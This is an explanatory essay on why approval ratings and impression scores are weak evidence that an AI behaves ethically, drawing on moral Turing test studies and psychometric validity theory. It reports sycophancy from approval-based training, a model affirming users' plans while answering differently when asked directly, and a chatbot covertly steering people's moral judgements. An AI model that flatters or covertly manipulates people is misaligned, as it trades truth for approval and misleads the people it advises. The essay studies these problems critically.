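# Why User Approval Ratings Are Weak Evidence That an AI Behaves Ethically

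## What do approval ratings measure, and how do they become evidence of ethics?

An approval rating is a user's favourable or unfavourable verdict on a response from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a click on a thumbs-up button or a choice between two answers. An impression score is a participant's answer to a research questionnaire about how moral, trustworthy or competent a system seemed. Most of these systems are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write new text. Companies collect ratings to improve their products, and academics collect scores to learn how people see machines. Some people cite high ratings or scores as evidence that an AI is ethical, but people can approve of a system for many reasons, only some of which have to do with ethics.

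In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (2023), Momen, De Visser and colleagues collected impression scores for Delphi, a system the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. A user types in an action and Delphi returns a short moral verdict, such as "it's okay". Its developers trained it on about 1.7 million examples of moral judgement to predict what people in the United States think of an action. Momen and colleagues presented it either as a humanlike robot or as a web page, and told participants to question it and work out whether it was morally competent and whether they could trust it.

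Participants gave both versions high scores for moral competence, morality and trustworthiness. They also faulted Delphi for offering no justifications and had little intention of relying on such a system in future. The team later published a journal version of the study with the same pattern of results.

Those findings seem at odds, since people are normally willing to use an adviser they think competent and trustworthy. Perhaps participants were scoring the answers they had just read, whereas relying on the system would mean trusting answers they had not seen. A separate project on AI moral advice is consistent with this. The University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* reports that even people who agreed with an AI's moral judgement expected to disagree with it in future. Alternatively, participants may have thought that nobody should hand moral decisions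 to a machine, however good it is. Either way, the scores did not measure willingness to rely on the system.

What people say about relying on a machine may also differ from what they do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), a team that includes three of the Delphi study's researchers, had 62 US military cadets work with an assistant for three months. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. Each cadet then answered a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, and answered it again after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths. About half shifted toward the recommendation, whether it came from the robot or the human. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the shift may have come from reconsidering the dilemma. But only asking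 the cadets whether they meant to rely on a robot would have revealed little about its effect on them.

The last sentence of the Delphi study's abstract describes the work as an evaluation of "a morally competent algorithm". Participants had rated Delphi's competence as high, and the abstract presents their opinion as a property of Delphi itself. Yet some of Delphi's verdicts were strange. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it called becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Someone who asks only a few ordinary questions may never see a pair of verdicts like that.

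Delphi also had a built-in advantage because a system that predicts common moral opinion will usually agree with a questioner who holds common opinions. High scores from such a questioner show that the system predicted those opinions well, which was a significant achievement in 2021, but they don't show whether the opinions are right.

### Thumbs, choices and questionnaires

Companies that run chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each reply. They use the clicks to find bad replies, to compare versions of a product and sometimes to train the next version. Clicks are easy to collect, and they come from people with real problems to solve. But a click rates the whole reply, so it does not show whether the user liked the speed, the tone, the correct answer or the compliment. Most users never click, and those who do may not resemble the rest.

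In a paired comparison a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Public leaderboards rank chatbots by such votes. Developers use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which they first build a preference model, meaning a model that predicts which response people prefer, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers do well by that model's predictions. In the usual version the preference model assigns each answer a single number, *r*, and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

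P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. That one number has to combine honesty, warmth, length and politeness. If raters reward agreement with their own beliefs, answers that agree with them get a higher number. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes this result in models trained to match users' beliefs, which have begun to produce answers that appeal to evaluators at the expense of truth. This tendency is called sycophancy.

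Questionnaires are used mostly in academic psychology and research on human–robot interaction. A participant watches or talks to a machine and then rates their agreement with a series of statements, often on a seven-point scale. One of the better-known questionnaires is the Perceived Moral Agency scale, which Jaime Banks published in 2019. It has ten items, divided between morality (the machine's sense of right and wrong) and dependency (how far it merely follows its programming or human controllers). The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for robot research, quotes Banks's definition of what the scale measures: people's attribution of agency or morality to a machine, "independent of whether it actually has agency or morality".

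So the instrument's own author ruled out reading it as a test of the machine. It is still a reasonable tool for finding out what makes people see a machine as a moral agent, and the HRI Scale Database gives it 85% on a checklist of good practice in scale development. The concept of perceived moral agency has also been useful to researchers. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* covers 36 studies and finds that humanlike behaviour and cultural context, among other things, encourage the perception. Others have since applied the concept to chatbots that give moral advice, as in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026).

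Researchers in this field are often careful about what their studies show. Zhang surveyed members of an online panel in China after they had a short text exchange with a chatbot. In PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, Zhang said that the study concerned users' perceptions and did not show that AI systems have moral emotions or moral agency. This caution tends to get lost when people later shorten "participants perceived the chatbot as moral" to "the chatbot is moral".

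### Five different claims

A person who cites ratings in favour of an AI may have any of these in mind:

1. **People liked it.** Users clicked the thumbs-up, or picked its answer over another.
2. **It seemed moral.** Participants gave it high impression scores for morality or trustworthiness.
3. **Its outputs were acceptable.** What it wrote was morally all right, for whatever reason. This is moral performance.
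4. **It is morally competent.** It can produce acceptable outputs because of the considerations that make them right.
5. **It acts ethically.** Its conduct is good across situations, including in its effects on people who never rate it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Haas and colleagues took the contrast between performance and competence from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language (competence) from the speaker's use of it on a given occasion (performance). They applied the contrast to AI in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. One of the paper's co-authors, the philosopher Joshua May, gave an example to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent judge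 changes the verdict for the party but not for the day. A system could get the standard cases right from memory without being able to tell which of these changes matters.

Researchers do not all use the word "competence" in the same way. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which is closer to conduct than a questionnaire score is. In a questionnaire, a "moral competence" score is a participant's opinion about the AI's competence. Two papers can therefore both report on an AI's moral competence when researchers measured the AI's ability in one and people's opinions of it in the other.

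Some favorable assessments of AI moral reasoning also don't rely on ratings. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that earlier research overstated the failings of language models. When leading models listed what a good analysis of a moral case should cover, their lists captured 83–89% of the considerations in human-written lists. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Both sides look at which considerations a model picks up, and neither would settle the disagreement by asking users whether they were pleased.

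### Where the inference slips

Most requests to a chatbot raise no moral question that the user would notice. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a recipe or a repaired spreadsheet, for example, has expressed no view of the system's morals. A developer who treats a rising share of thumbs-up clicks as a sign of better values is assuming that users were judging values.

The step from seeming moral to producing acceptable outputs assumes that participants' scores follow what the system wrote, but they do so only in part. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that, across four studies with more than 2,600 participants, people trusted human advisers more than AI advisers that gave the same advice. People can even form impressions before there is any moral output to judge. *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* describes three studies in which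 people encountered humanoid robots that had done nothing of moral significance. In the first, judgements of the robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness arose together, and the second suggested that these judgements together led to more positive perceptions. The pattern became unstable in the third study, where people met a robot in person, so it is not a law, but it is enough to show that a robot can score above the minimum for morality without behaving morally.

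Journalists can make the same step in a single sentence. *Scientific American* reported that two studies had found the advice of leading language models to be at least as good as that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. It then described one study as finding "no significant difference" in the *perceived* value of the advice. Such comparisons can show how readers received the advice, but "as good as" is a claim about the advice itself.

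*From acceptable outputs to competence.* Even if the raters are excellent judges and every answer they saw was acceptable, the answers could still be imitations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarises what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model may reproduce the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. May told UAB Reporter, "You can perform well but not understand." An imitation is most likely to fail on a case unlike any in the training text, and raters will not have seen that case either.

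*From competence to conduct.* People often know what is right and do something else, and an AI likewise may not act on its best moral analysis when it has a task to finish. Its conduct also affects people outside the conversation. A landlord might ask a chatbot for a letter that will scare a tenant into leaving, get one full of invented legal threats, and click the thumbs-up. The tenant has the best grounds for complaint but cannot rate the response.

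Ethical behavior can also get a low rating. A chatbot that refuses to write the letter will annoy the landlord, who may give it a thumbs-down.

### How weak is weak evidence?

Evidence favours a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one, or a probability of about 91%.

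Suppose, for illustration, that an ethical AI earns high ratings 90% of the time, and an AI that is merely good at pleasing people earns them 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125. If we start with 100 systems of each kind, 170 earn high ratings, and 90 of those are ethical. Someone who initially thought a system was equally likely to be either kind should therefore raise the probability that it is ethical from 50% to about 53% after learning of its high ratings.

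Low ratings are more informative than high ones in this example. Ten of the ethical systems and 20 of the agreeable ones get low ratings, so a low rating reduces the probability that a system is ethical from 50% to 33%.

A bigger sample does not fix the problem. If each of those 200 systems goes through one study, adding participants will make each average more precise, but the 80 agreeable systems that please people will still get high ratings. Repeating the study helps only to the extent that the results are independent. Ten independent high results would raise the 50% to about 76%. But whatever pleased the first group of participants will probably please the next nine, and if the first result completely determines the others, ten studies provide no more evidence than one.

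High ratings are still some evidence that a system is ethical, but how strong depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a crude system that insults its users and earns high ratings only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9, and a high rating raises the probability that the system is ethical from 50% to 90%. Ratings can therefore rule out an openly nasty system fairly well, but they are bad at ruling out one that is good at being liked, and training on approval can produce such systems. If that training raises the agreeable system's rate of high ratings from 80% to 95%, the ratio drops to about 0.95. A high rating then becomes slight evidence *against* the claim that the system is ethical, lowering the probability from 50% to just under 49%.

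## How do people rate AI moral advice, and what do the studies show?

Studies that ask people to rate an AI's moral advice draw heavily on the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted this into a Moral Turing Test, in which the judge may ask only about morality. A machine that the judge cannot tell from a human counts as a moral agent by this standard.

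Allen and his co-authors saw that a machine might talk well about morality and still behave badly. They sketched another version of the test, in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a human and a machine actually did, with nothing to identify either. But the judge could recognize the machine because it behaved better than people do, and it would be odd to fail it for that. So they also proposed a comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judge says whether one of the two is less moral instead of guessing which is the machine. The machine passes unless the judge picks it as the less moral one.

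A machine passes the comparative test when a particular judge rates it no worse than a particular human. If that human has poor morals, passing is weak evidence that the machine's are good, so the first question about any study of this kind is who the human was.

### Students, ordinary people and a columnist

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of both tests. They used ten short descriptions of people breaking rules. Five of the acts did harm, such as robbing a stranger at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. The human explanations came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, and the team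 kept the answers that its raters ranked highest. Participants therefore compared remarks about other people's behaviour, not the behaviour of the AI or the students.

The 286 US adults in the analysis read the ten pairs without knowing that a machine had written any of the responses. They compared each pair on ten qualities, such as which response was more rational and which responder was more virtuous, and could answer "no preference". Only seven participants guessed afterwards that an AI had written some of the responses.

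When asked about intelligence, participants picked GPT-4 over the student in about three more pairs, on average, than they picked the student over GPT-4. This lead was 2.4 pairs for rationality, 2.1 for agreement, 1.5 for trustworthiness and 1.2 for virtue, and there was no lead for compassion. The preference was thus strongest for qualities that show on the surface of a well-organised paragraph, and weaker for the ones that matter most to a claim about ethics.

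The overall effect size was *r* = 0.64, which is large by the usual conventions. But this *r* mostly reflects how consistently participants leaned the same way, not how far they leaned. Most people preferred the AI's passages only slightly, with the typical participant leaning toward GPT-4 by 1.4 pairs out of ten.

Undergraduates in an introductory course are also a weak comparison group, even when researchers pick out their best work. Aharoni and colleagues suggested that later studies use people with training in ethics. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared AI writing with that of ordinary Americans in one study and of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the *New York Times* ethics columnist, in a second. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters in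 the first study found a GPT model's explanations slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than people's. In the second, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column. They scored GPT-4o's advice higher than his for morality, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and correctness, and about the same for nuance.

The preprint title of that paper was that GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance". The published title is that the model "rivals" the ethicist, and only in "perceived" moral expertise, which is a much better description of the raters' judgments. The Decoder, however, reported in its headline that the model outperformed "human experts", although the study included only one.

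Another possible problem with the comparison is that GPT-4o may have been trained on Appiah's own answers, since some of the columns may have appeared before its training data ended. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this by choosing 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in his style and readers would judge the advice more by its content.

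Meincke and colleagues recruited 100 people online, 69 business students, and 18 ethics experts (academics and clergy), 17 of whom took part. Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7 without knowing the source. The ratings for GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly, and any advantage for Appiah was unlikely to exceed about a quarter of a point. Scientific American reported this result as "no significant difference". Other participants read both answers to a dilemma and had to choose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's in 57% of cases.

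Eleven experts made these either/or choices, and they picked GPT-4's advice over the columnist's 55.5% of the time. The paper later describes this part of the work as having established that experts judge the two kinds of advice equally valuable, but eleven people are too few to show that. The 95% confidence interval on their preference runs from odds of about 0.5 to odds of 3, so a typical expert might pick the AI's advice anywhere from a third to three quarters of the time. The result is still a reason to doubt that GPT-4's advice struck experts as obviously bad.

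### What happens when people know the source

All of these participants rated text with no author named. Real users normally know they are talking to a machine, and this changes their judgments. Meincke and colleagues measured the change by randomly assigning 642 people to one of three groups and showing everyone five of the 20 dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
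|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with labels | Which answer was more useful | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, without labels | Which answer was more useful | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues mainly present the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% as people overcoming a prejudice once they see how good the advice is, but they acknowledge that a change in the question's wording may account for part of it. The first group said whose advice they would want, while the second said which of two texts was more useful. Someone can admire a chatbot's answer and still want to hear from a person. A programming error also removed the attention checks planned after each dilemma.

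The last two rows allow a cleaner comparison because those groups answered the same question about the same texts. Removing the labels raised the AI's share by about seven percentage points, so a preference for one adviser over another is partly a reaction to who the reader thinks is speaking. This fits the University of Kent's finding that people trust human advisers more when the advice is identical. The reaction may be reasonable, since a columnist has a reputation to lose and readers can write in to complain. But studies with labels and studies without them measure somewhat different things.

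*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) examined who people think wrote an answer when they aren't told. The study collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older OpenAI models in the GPT-3.5 family. New participants read the answers, guessed who had written each one (with a small payment for every correct guess) and said whether they agreed. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them.

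In a study by Garcia and colleagues, participants agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones in the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. They tended to guess that a person had written the answers they liked. The researchers suggest that this reflects favouritism toward one's own group, but participants may instead have disliked an answer first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. The study didn't randomly assign beliefs about who wrote each answer, so its data can't separate the two explanations. Meincke and colleagues did assign authorship labels at random, and found that the label itself caused the difference in ratings.

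Aharoni and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the AI. After the blind ratings, they told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked which one. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but 80.1% of participants identified the AI more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original Moral Turing Test while passing the comparative one. The team suggests that the quality of GPT-4's answers may have revealed that it was the AI. Allen and his co-authors had proposed the comparative version because of this possibility. But about 70% of participants named word choice as a clue, and the same share named length, so they may have identified the AI without judging quality.

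The same participants were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, averaging 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. People in the Delphi study had been similarly reluctant to rely on a system they had rated highly.

### What a blind preference can establish

Dilemmas sent to an advice columnist have no answer key, so it is reasonable to have careful readers rate the replies without knowing who wrote them. Blinding keeps both enthusiasm for AI and hostility to it from affecting the ratings. Aharoni and colleagues registered two predictions before collecting data and reported that one had failed, which suggests they weren't picking results. Meincke and colleagues had a journal accept the plan for their main experiment in advance, and their pilot went beyond the general public to include people who teach ethics or counsel others for a living. A newspaper editor hiring a columnist would also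 rely largely on how the advice reads to thoughtful people.

Some philosophers still defend the Moral Turing Test. Bohn argued for it in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot responded in 2024, and Bohn replied to her in 2025.

There is fairly solid evidence that people accept AI moral advice at least as readily as advice from other people, including a distinguished philosopher, when they don't know where it came from. Several teams have found this using different raters and different human writers. Readers did not find the moral writing of GPT-4, a model from 2023, crude or cold.

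Meincke and colleagues "operationalize advice quality as the perceived usefulness", plus the preference for one answer over the other. Advice can be useful to someone and still be wrong. A man who wants to keep an inheritance from his sister, for example, may find a graceful argument for doing so very useful. Meincke and colleagues no longer mention this definition when they write, near the end of their paper, that AI "can offer sound advice even in ethically charged domains", and nobody in the study checked whether the advice was sound.

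The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related objection in Scientific American. He argued that a rater who skims Appiah's answer may resist a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought. Marcus called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average verdict of casual raters is more reliable than Appiah's. His objection is reasonable for the online samples but applies less to the ethics experts, though they too were judging usefulness.

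Readers may also be responding to the prose. Terwiesch, who co-wrote the Appiah comparison, told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's advice is hard to separate from its delivery, because a skilled persuader can also persuade you that the advice is good. In Aharoni's study, GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer than the students' (an average of 405 characters against 324), which left more room for reasons. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the preference for GPT-4 to its style.

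The evidence on style is mixed. Garcia and colleagues found that length and typing errors affected whether people thought a human had written an answer, but not whether they agreed with it. When the team had a model make one set of AI answers shorter and sloppier, participants agreed about equally with the AI and human answers in the hardest dilemmas, which suggests that polish had helped the AI. But the team rewrote only the weaker model's answers, and the original preference for that model was not statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues matched the style of the two advisers and still found a slight preference for the AI, so style probably doesn't fully explain the preference. In four of their dilemmas, the AI's share was lower among people who had read the labelled answers than among people who had seen only the dilemma. Most of these were less emotional cases, such as moving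 unattended beach gear, where Appiah told the reader plainly what to do and GPT-4 was more abstract.

These comparisons also can't show that a system is consistent. Aharoni and colleagues kept only GPT-4's first answer to each of ten questions, so a participant who read one good answer about a robbery couldn't tell whether the next would contradict it. The researchers warn that such models can answer differently when the wording changes, or even when it doesn't, and recommend sampling many answers to many versions of each question.

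Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, argue that even the version of the moral Turing test built on descriptions of actions does not measure conduct, because judging whether an act is right is a different ability from acting rightly. They cite an earlier critique by Arnold and Scheutz, who held that a test of morality should look at what an agent does in actual situations. Ratings still have some value, since a system that could not recognise a wrong would probably have trouble avoiding one. But a system that can recognise wrongs may still behave very badly. Aharoni and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could make the usual distinction between moral and conventional wrongs, "but so can criminal psychopaths". They doubted that current models had moral intelligence and took their results as a warning that people might accept harmful advice uncritically.

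### When people talk to the adviser and then act

In all of these comparisons, people read finished text about somebody else's problem. Two studies from 2026 come closer to ordinary use. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with GPT-5.5, others with another participant, and a control group decided alone. The researchers truthfully told participants which kind of adviser they would have.

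People who talked to the AI rated it far more highly. Its average trustworthiness score was 5.6 out of 7, against 4.4 for the human advisers, and the gaps in rationality and advice quality were about as large. All of these differences were close to one standard deviation. So knowing the source doesn't always count against an AI. But the human advisers were strangers from an online panel, who wrote about 65 words per conversation on average while GPT-5.5 wrote 525. Many of them hardly gave any reasons, so outscoring them is much weaker evidence of good moral advice than outscoring Appiah.

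Participants found the AI much more convincing than the human adviser, but it did not visibly change how much they donated. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The data support the view that the two kinds of adviser had the same effect, but it is less clear whether talking to the AI slightly reduced giving compared with no advice.

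Maier and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 directly how it would split the £97, and it gave everything to charity all 20 times. When it named a figure in the conversations, it recommended an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The team explains this as the model adapting to the person it was talking to. By their coding, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the participant was planning, compared with 47% of the human advisers. There may be no correct donation, and advising a stranger to give away every penny might be poor advice, but participants who rated the adviser highly for honesty didn't know that it gave such a different answer when asked directly.

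In the other study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people judged a set of moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgement and four with a neutral one. Only the instructed chatbot changed their judgements, making some stricter and others more lenient, and the effect was larger two weeks later. This contrasts sharply with the donation study, although GPT-5.5 had no instructions to persuade anyone in that study, and the outcome was money rather than an opinion.

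Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them, and they rated the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. With 53 participants, the study could have missed a small difference in the ratings. Asking about honesty instead of likability might have worked better, but people who had not noticed the manipulation would have had little reason to rate the two chatbots differently. The researchers knew which chatbot was manipulating people because they had written its instructions, and they could not have worked it out from the ratings.

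## What would make a rating a valid measure of moral competence?

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in the early 1950s, when American schools, hospitals and businesses were using large numbers of psychological tests. A committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) how to check a test of something nobody can observe directly.

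They distinguished four kinds of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later outcome, and concurrent validity if they agree with an outcome measured at about the same time. Psychologists call such an outcome a criterion. An employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test is still useful if its scores predict something the employer does care about. A test has content validity if its questions fairly sample a defined subject, as when a teacher draws the words in a spelling test from the list that pupils had to learn. Construct validity matters when no outcome or list of content fully defines the attribute being tested, as with anxiety or honesty. Researchers have to infer such an attribute, called a construct, from several imperfect signs.

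Moral competence in an AI is a construct, and no single event would prove to everyone that a chatbot has it. A company that wants to predict subscription renewals, by contrast, can check thumbs-up clicks against actual renewals.

Agreement with an expert's opinion does not by itself make a rating valid. Cronbach and Meehl considered a psychologist who scores patients for "compulsive rigidity" by whether they count the dots in a figure, then checks the scores against a psychiatrist's ratings. When questioned, the psychiatrist admits that one patient seemed easygoing but leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots. Rigidity, they wrote, is not intended to mean "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". Likewise, moral competence does not mean the impression an AI makes on users or ethicists. If it did, impression scores would be valid by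 definition.

### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things. They called these laws a nomological network. Some laws connect one construct to another, such as anxiety to depression, and some connect a construct to things people can observe. Without any connections to observable things, nobody could test the theory.

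They illustrated this with an invented test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) If a psychologist claims only that the test predicts sweating, this correlation is all the evidence needed. But if the claim is that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

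We can use more evidence to decide between the two. In the example, scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how much painful shocks disrupt a student's thinking. Patients diagnosed with anxiety score highest. Scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which makes the ambition theory hard to defend. No single result is decisive, but a rival theory would have to explain all of them.

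A theory of moral competence might predict that a more competent AI changes its advice when a morally relevant fact changes, and keeps it when only the names change. To be a valid measure, approval ratings would have to be higher for systems that behave this way, and they should not rise much when an editor only improves the prose. Cronbach and Meehl noted that if coaching raises test scores without improving schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Training a chatbot on approval ratings is a kind of coaching, so we should also check whether its conduct improves along with its ratings.

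People also have to accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. The problem is worse for morality. Someone who thinks a good adviser should always maximise welfare and someone who thinks it should never recommend a lie will disagree about which systems are competent, and so about whether a scale identifies them. A researcher can still validate a scale, but only as a measure of moral competence under a stated account of what that competence is.

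Cronbach and Meehl thought validation should estimate a test's degree of validity rather than pass or fail it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 16%, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 36%. That share is then between 36% and 84%. Nobody has published bounds like these for the moral impression scores in the Delphi study or the comparisons with GPT-4. Calculating them would require at least one other measure of the systems' morality.

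### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned part of this theory into a procedure. It starts from the observation that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. A rating of honesty depends on how honest the person is, but also on the rating form and the habits of whoever fills it in. Differences in scores that come from the method are called method variance.

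Researchers who measure one trait in one way cannot separate the two. They need at least two traits and at least two methods, and they need to measure every trait by every method. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of correlations between all the resulting scores. Campbell and Fiske applied four tests to it:

1. **Different methods agree about the same trait.** The correlation between, say, rated honesty and honesty on a behavioural test should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is convergent validity.
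2. **They agree more about the same trait than about different traits.** Rated honesty should correlate more strongly with tested honesty than with tested courtesy.
3. **The trait matters more than the method.** Rated honesty should also correlate more strongly with tested honesty than with rated courtesy, even though the two ratings come from the same people using the same form.
4. **The traits are related in the same way under every method.** If honesty is closer to courtesy than to poise in the ratings, it should be closer to courtesy in the behavioural tests too.

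The last three concern discriminant validity, which is evidence that a measure does not merely track something it was meant to differ from. Campbell and Fiske remarked that the need to compare tested honesty with tested courtesy might seem too obvious to state, but published measures frequently failed this requirement. In their made-up example matrix, two traits correlate 0.51 when measured by the same method and 0.22 when measured by different methods. The difference indicates how much the shared method contributes to the correlation.

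The matrix also helps distinguish reliability from validity, which Campbell and Fiske treated as two ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Giving participants the same questionnaire about a chatbot a week later mostly tests reliability. Giving it to new participants is only slightly closer to a test of validity, because they will read the same fluent text and answer the same questions. Comparing the first group's scores with a record of what the chatbot did when nobody was rating it would be much closer.

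### Honesty in the classroom

One of the earliest matrices of this kind came from Kelley and Krey, who in 1934 measured the character of schoolchildren by asking their peers to rate them and by giving them a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske reprinted the results for four traits, which were the most valid of the eight in the study. These are the correlations with peer-rated honesty:

| Measure | Correlation with peer-rated honesty |
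|---|---|
| Peer-rated honesty (its own reliability) | 0.80 |
| Peer-rated school drive | 0.78 |
| Peer-rated courtesy | 0.74 |
| Peer-rated poise | 0.65 |
| School drive on the association test | 0.15 |
| Courtesy on the association test | 0.14 |
| Honesty on the association test | 0.12 |
| Poise on the association test | 0.08 |

Ratings of children's honesty correlated with ratings of their drive almost as strongly as the honesty ratings correlated with each other. The honesty ratings correlated very weakly with honesty scores on the association test, and slightly more strongly with its drive and courtesy scores. Campbell and Fiske described the whole matrix as showing strong method factors and "almost total invalidity".

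The association test was a poor instrument, however. Its honesty score had a reliability of only 0.38, and a noisy measure cannot correlate strongly with anything. The usual correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.12 / √(0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 0.22.

If the two measures of honesty were both free of random error, they might correlate at about 0.22, which is nearly twice the raw figure but still weak. The same correction raises the correlation between rated honesty and rated courtesy from 0.74 to 0.91, but 0.91 is probably too high, because the same people gave both ratings and their errors are likely to overlap.

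Despite these data, the peers may have been right about who was honest. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that when two supposed measures of a construct disagree, we cannot tell from the correlation alone which measure is at fault, or whether the construct itself is. The association test may not have measured honesty at all. And perhaps honest children really were courteous and hard-working. But if both methods had measured a single quality of good character, every peer rating should have correlated fairly well with every association score. All sixteen of those correlations fall between 0.01 and 0.16, so the association test hardly measured whatever the peer ratings had in common.

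Campbell and Fiske also found ratings that did much better. In a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, the trainees rated themselves and the three teammates they had lived with for six days, and the assessment staff also rated the trainees. Staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.82 for talkativeness but only 0.26 for conscientiousness, even though the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own. Teammate ratings and self-ratings correlated at 0.43 for talkativeness and 0.21 for conscientiousness.

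People rate some traits more easily than others. Talkativeness is easy to rate because anyone in the room can hear it, but conscientiousness is harder because it shows partly in what someone does alone. Similarly, a participant judging a chatbot can see how fluent it is, but its honesty depends on facts the participant may have no way to check.

### What an alpha of 0.824 shows

Aharoni and colleagues scored each participant's preferences on each of the ten qualities, from "intelligent" to "virtuous". Scores ranged from −10 for always preferring GPT-4 to +10 for always preferring the student. The researchers had decided in advance to combine the items if Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly the items on a scale correlate with one another, was above 0.80. It was 0.824, so they averaged all ten scores into a single score for overall quality.

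Alpha depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*. If the items vary about equally,

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

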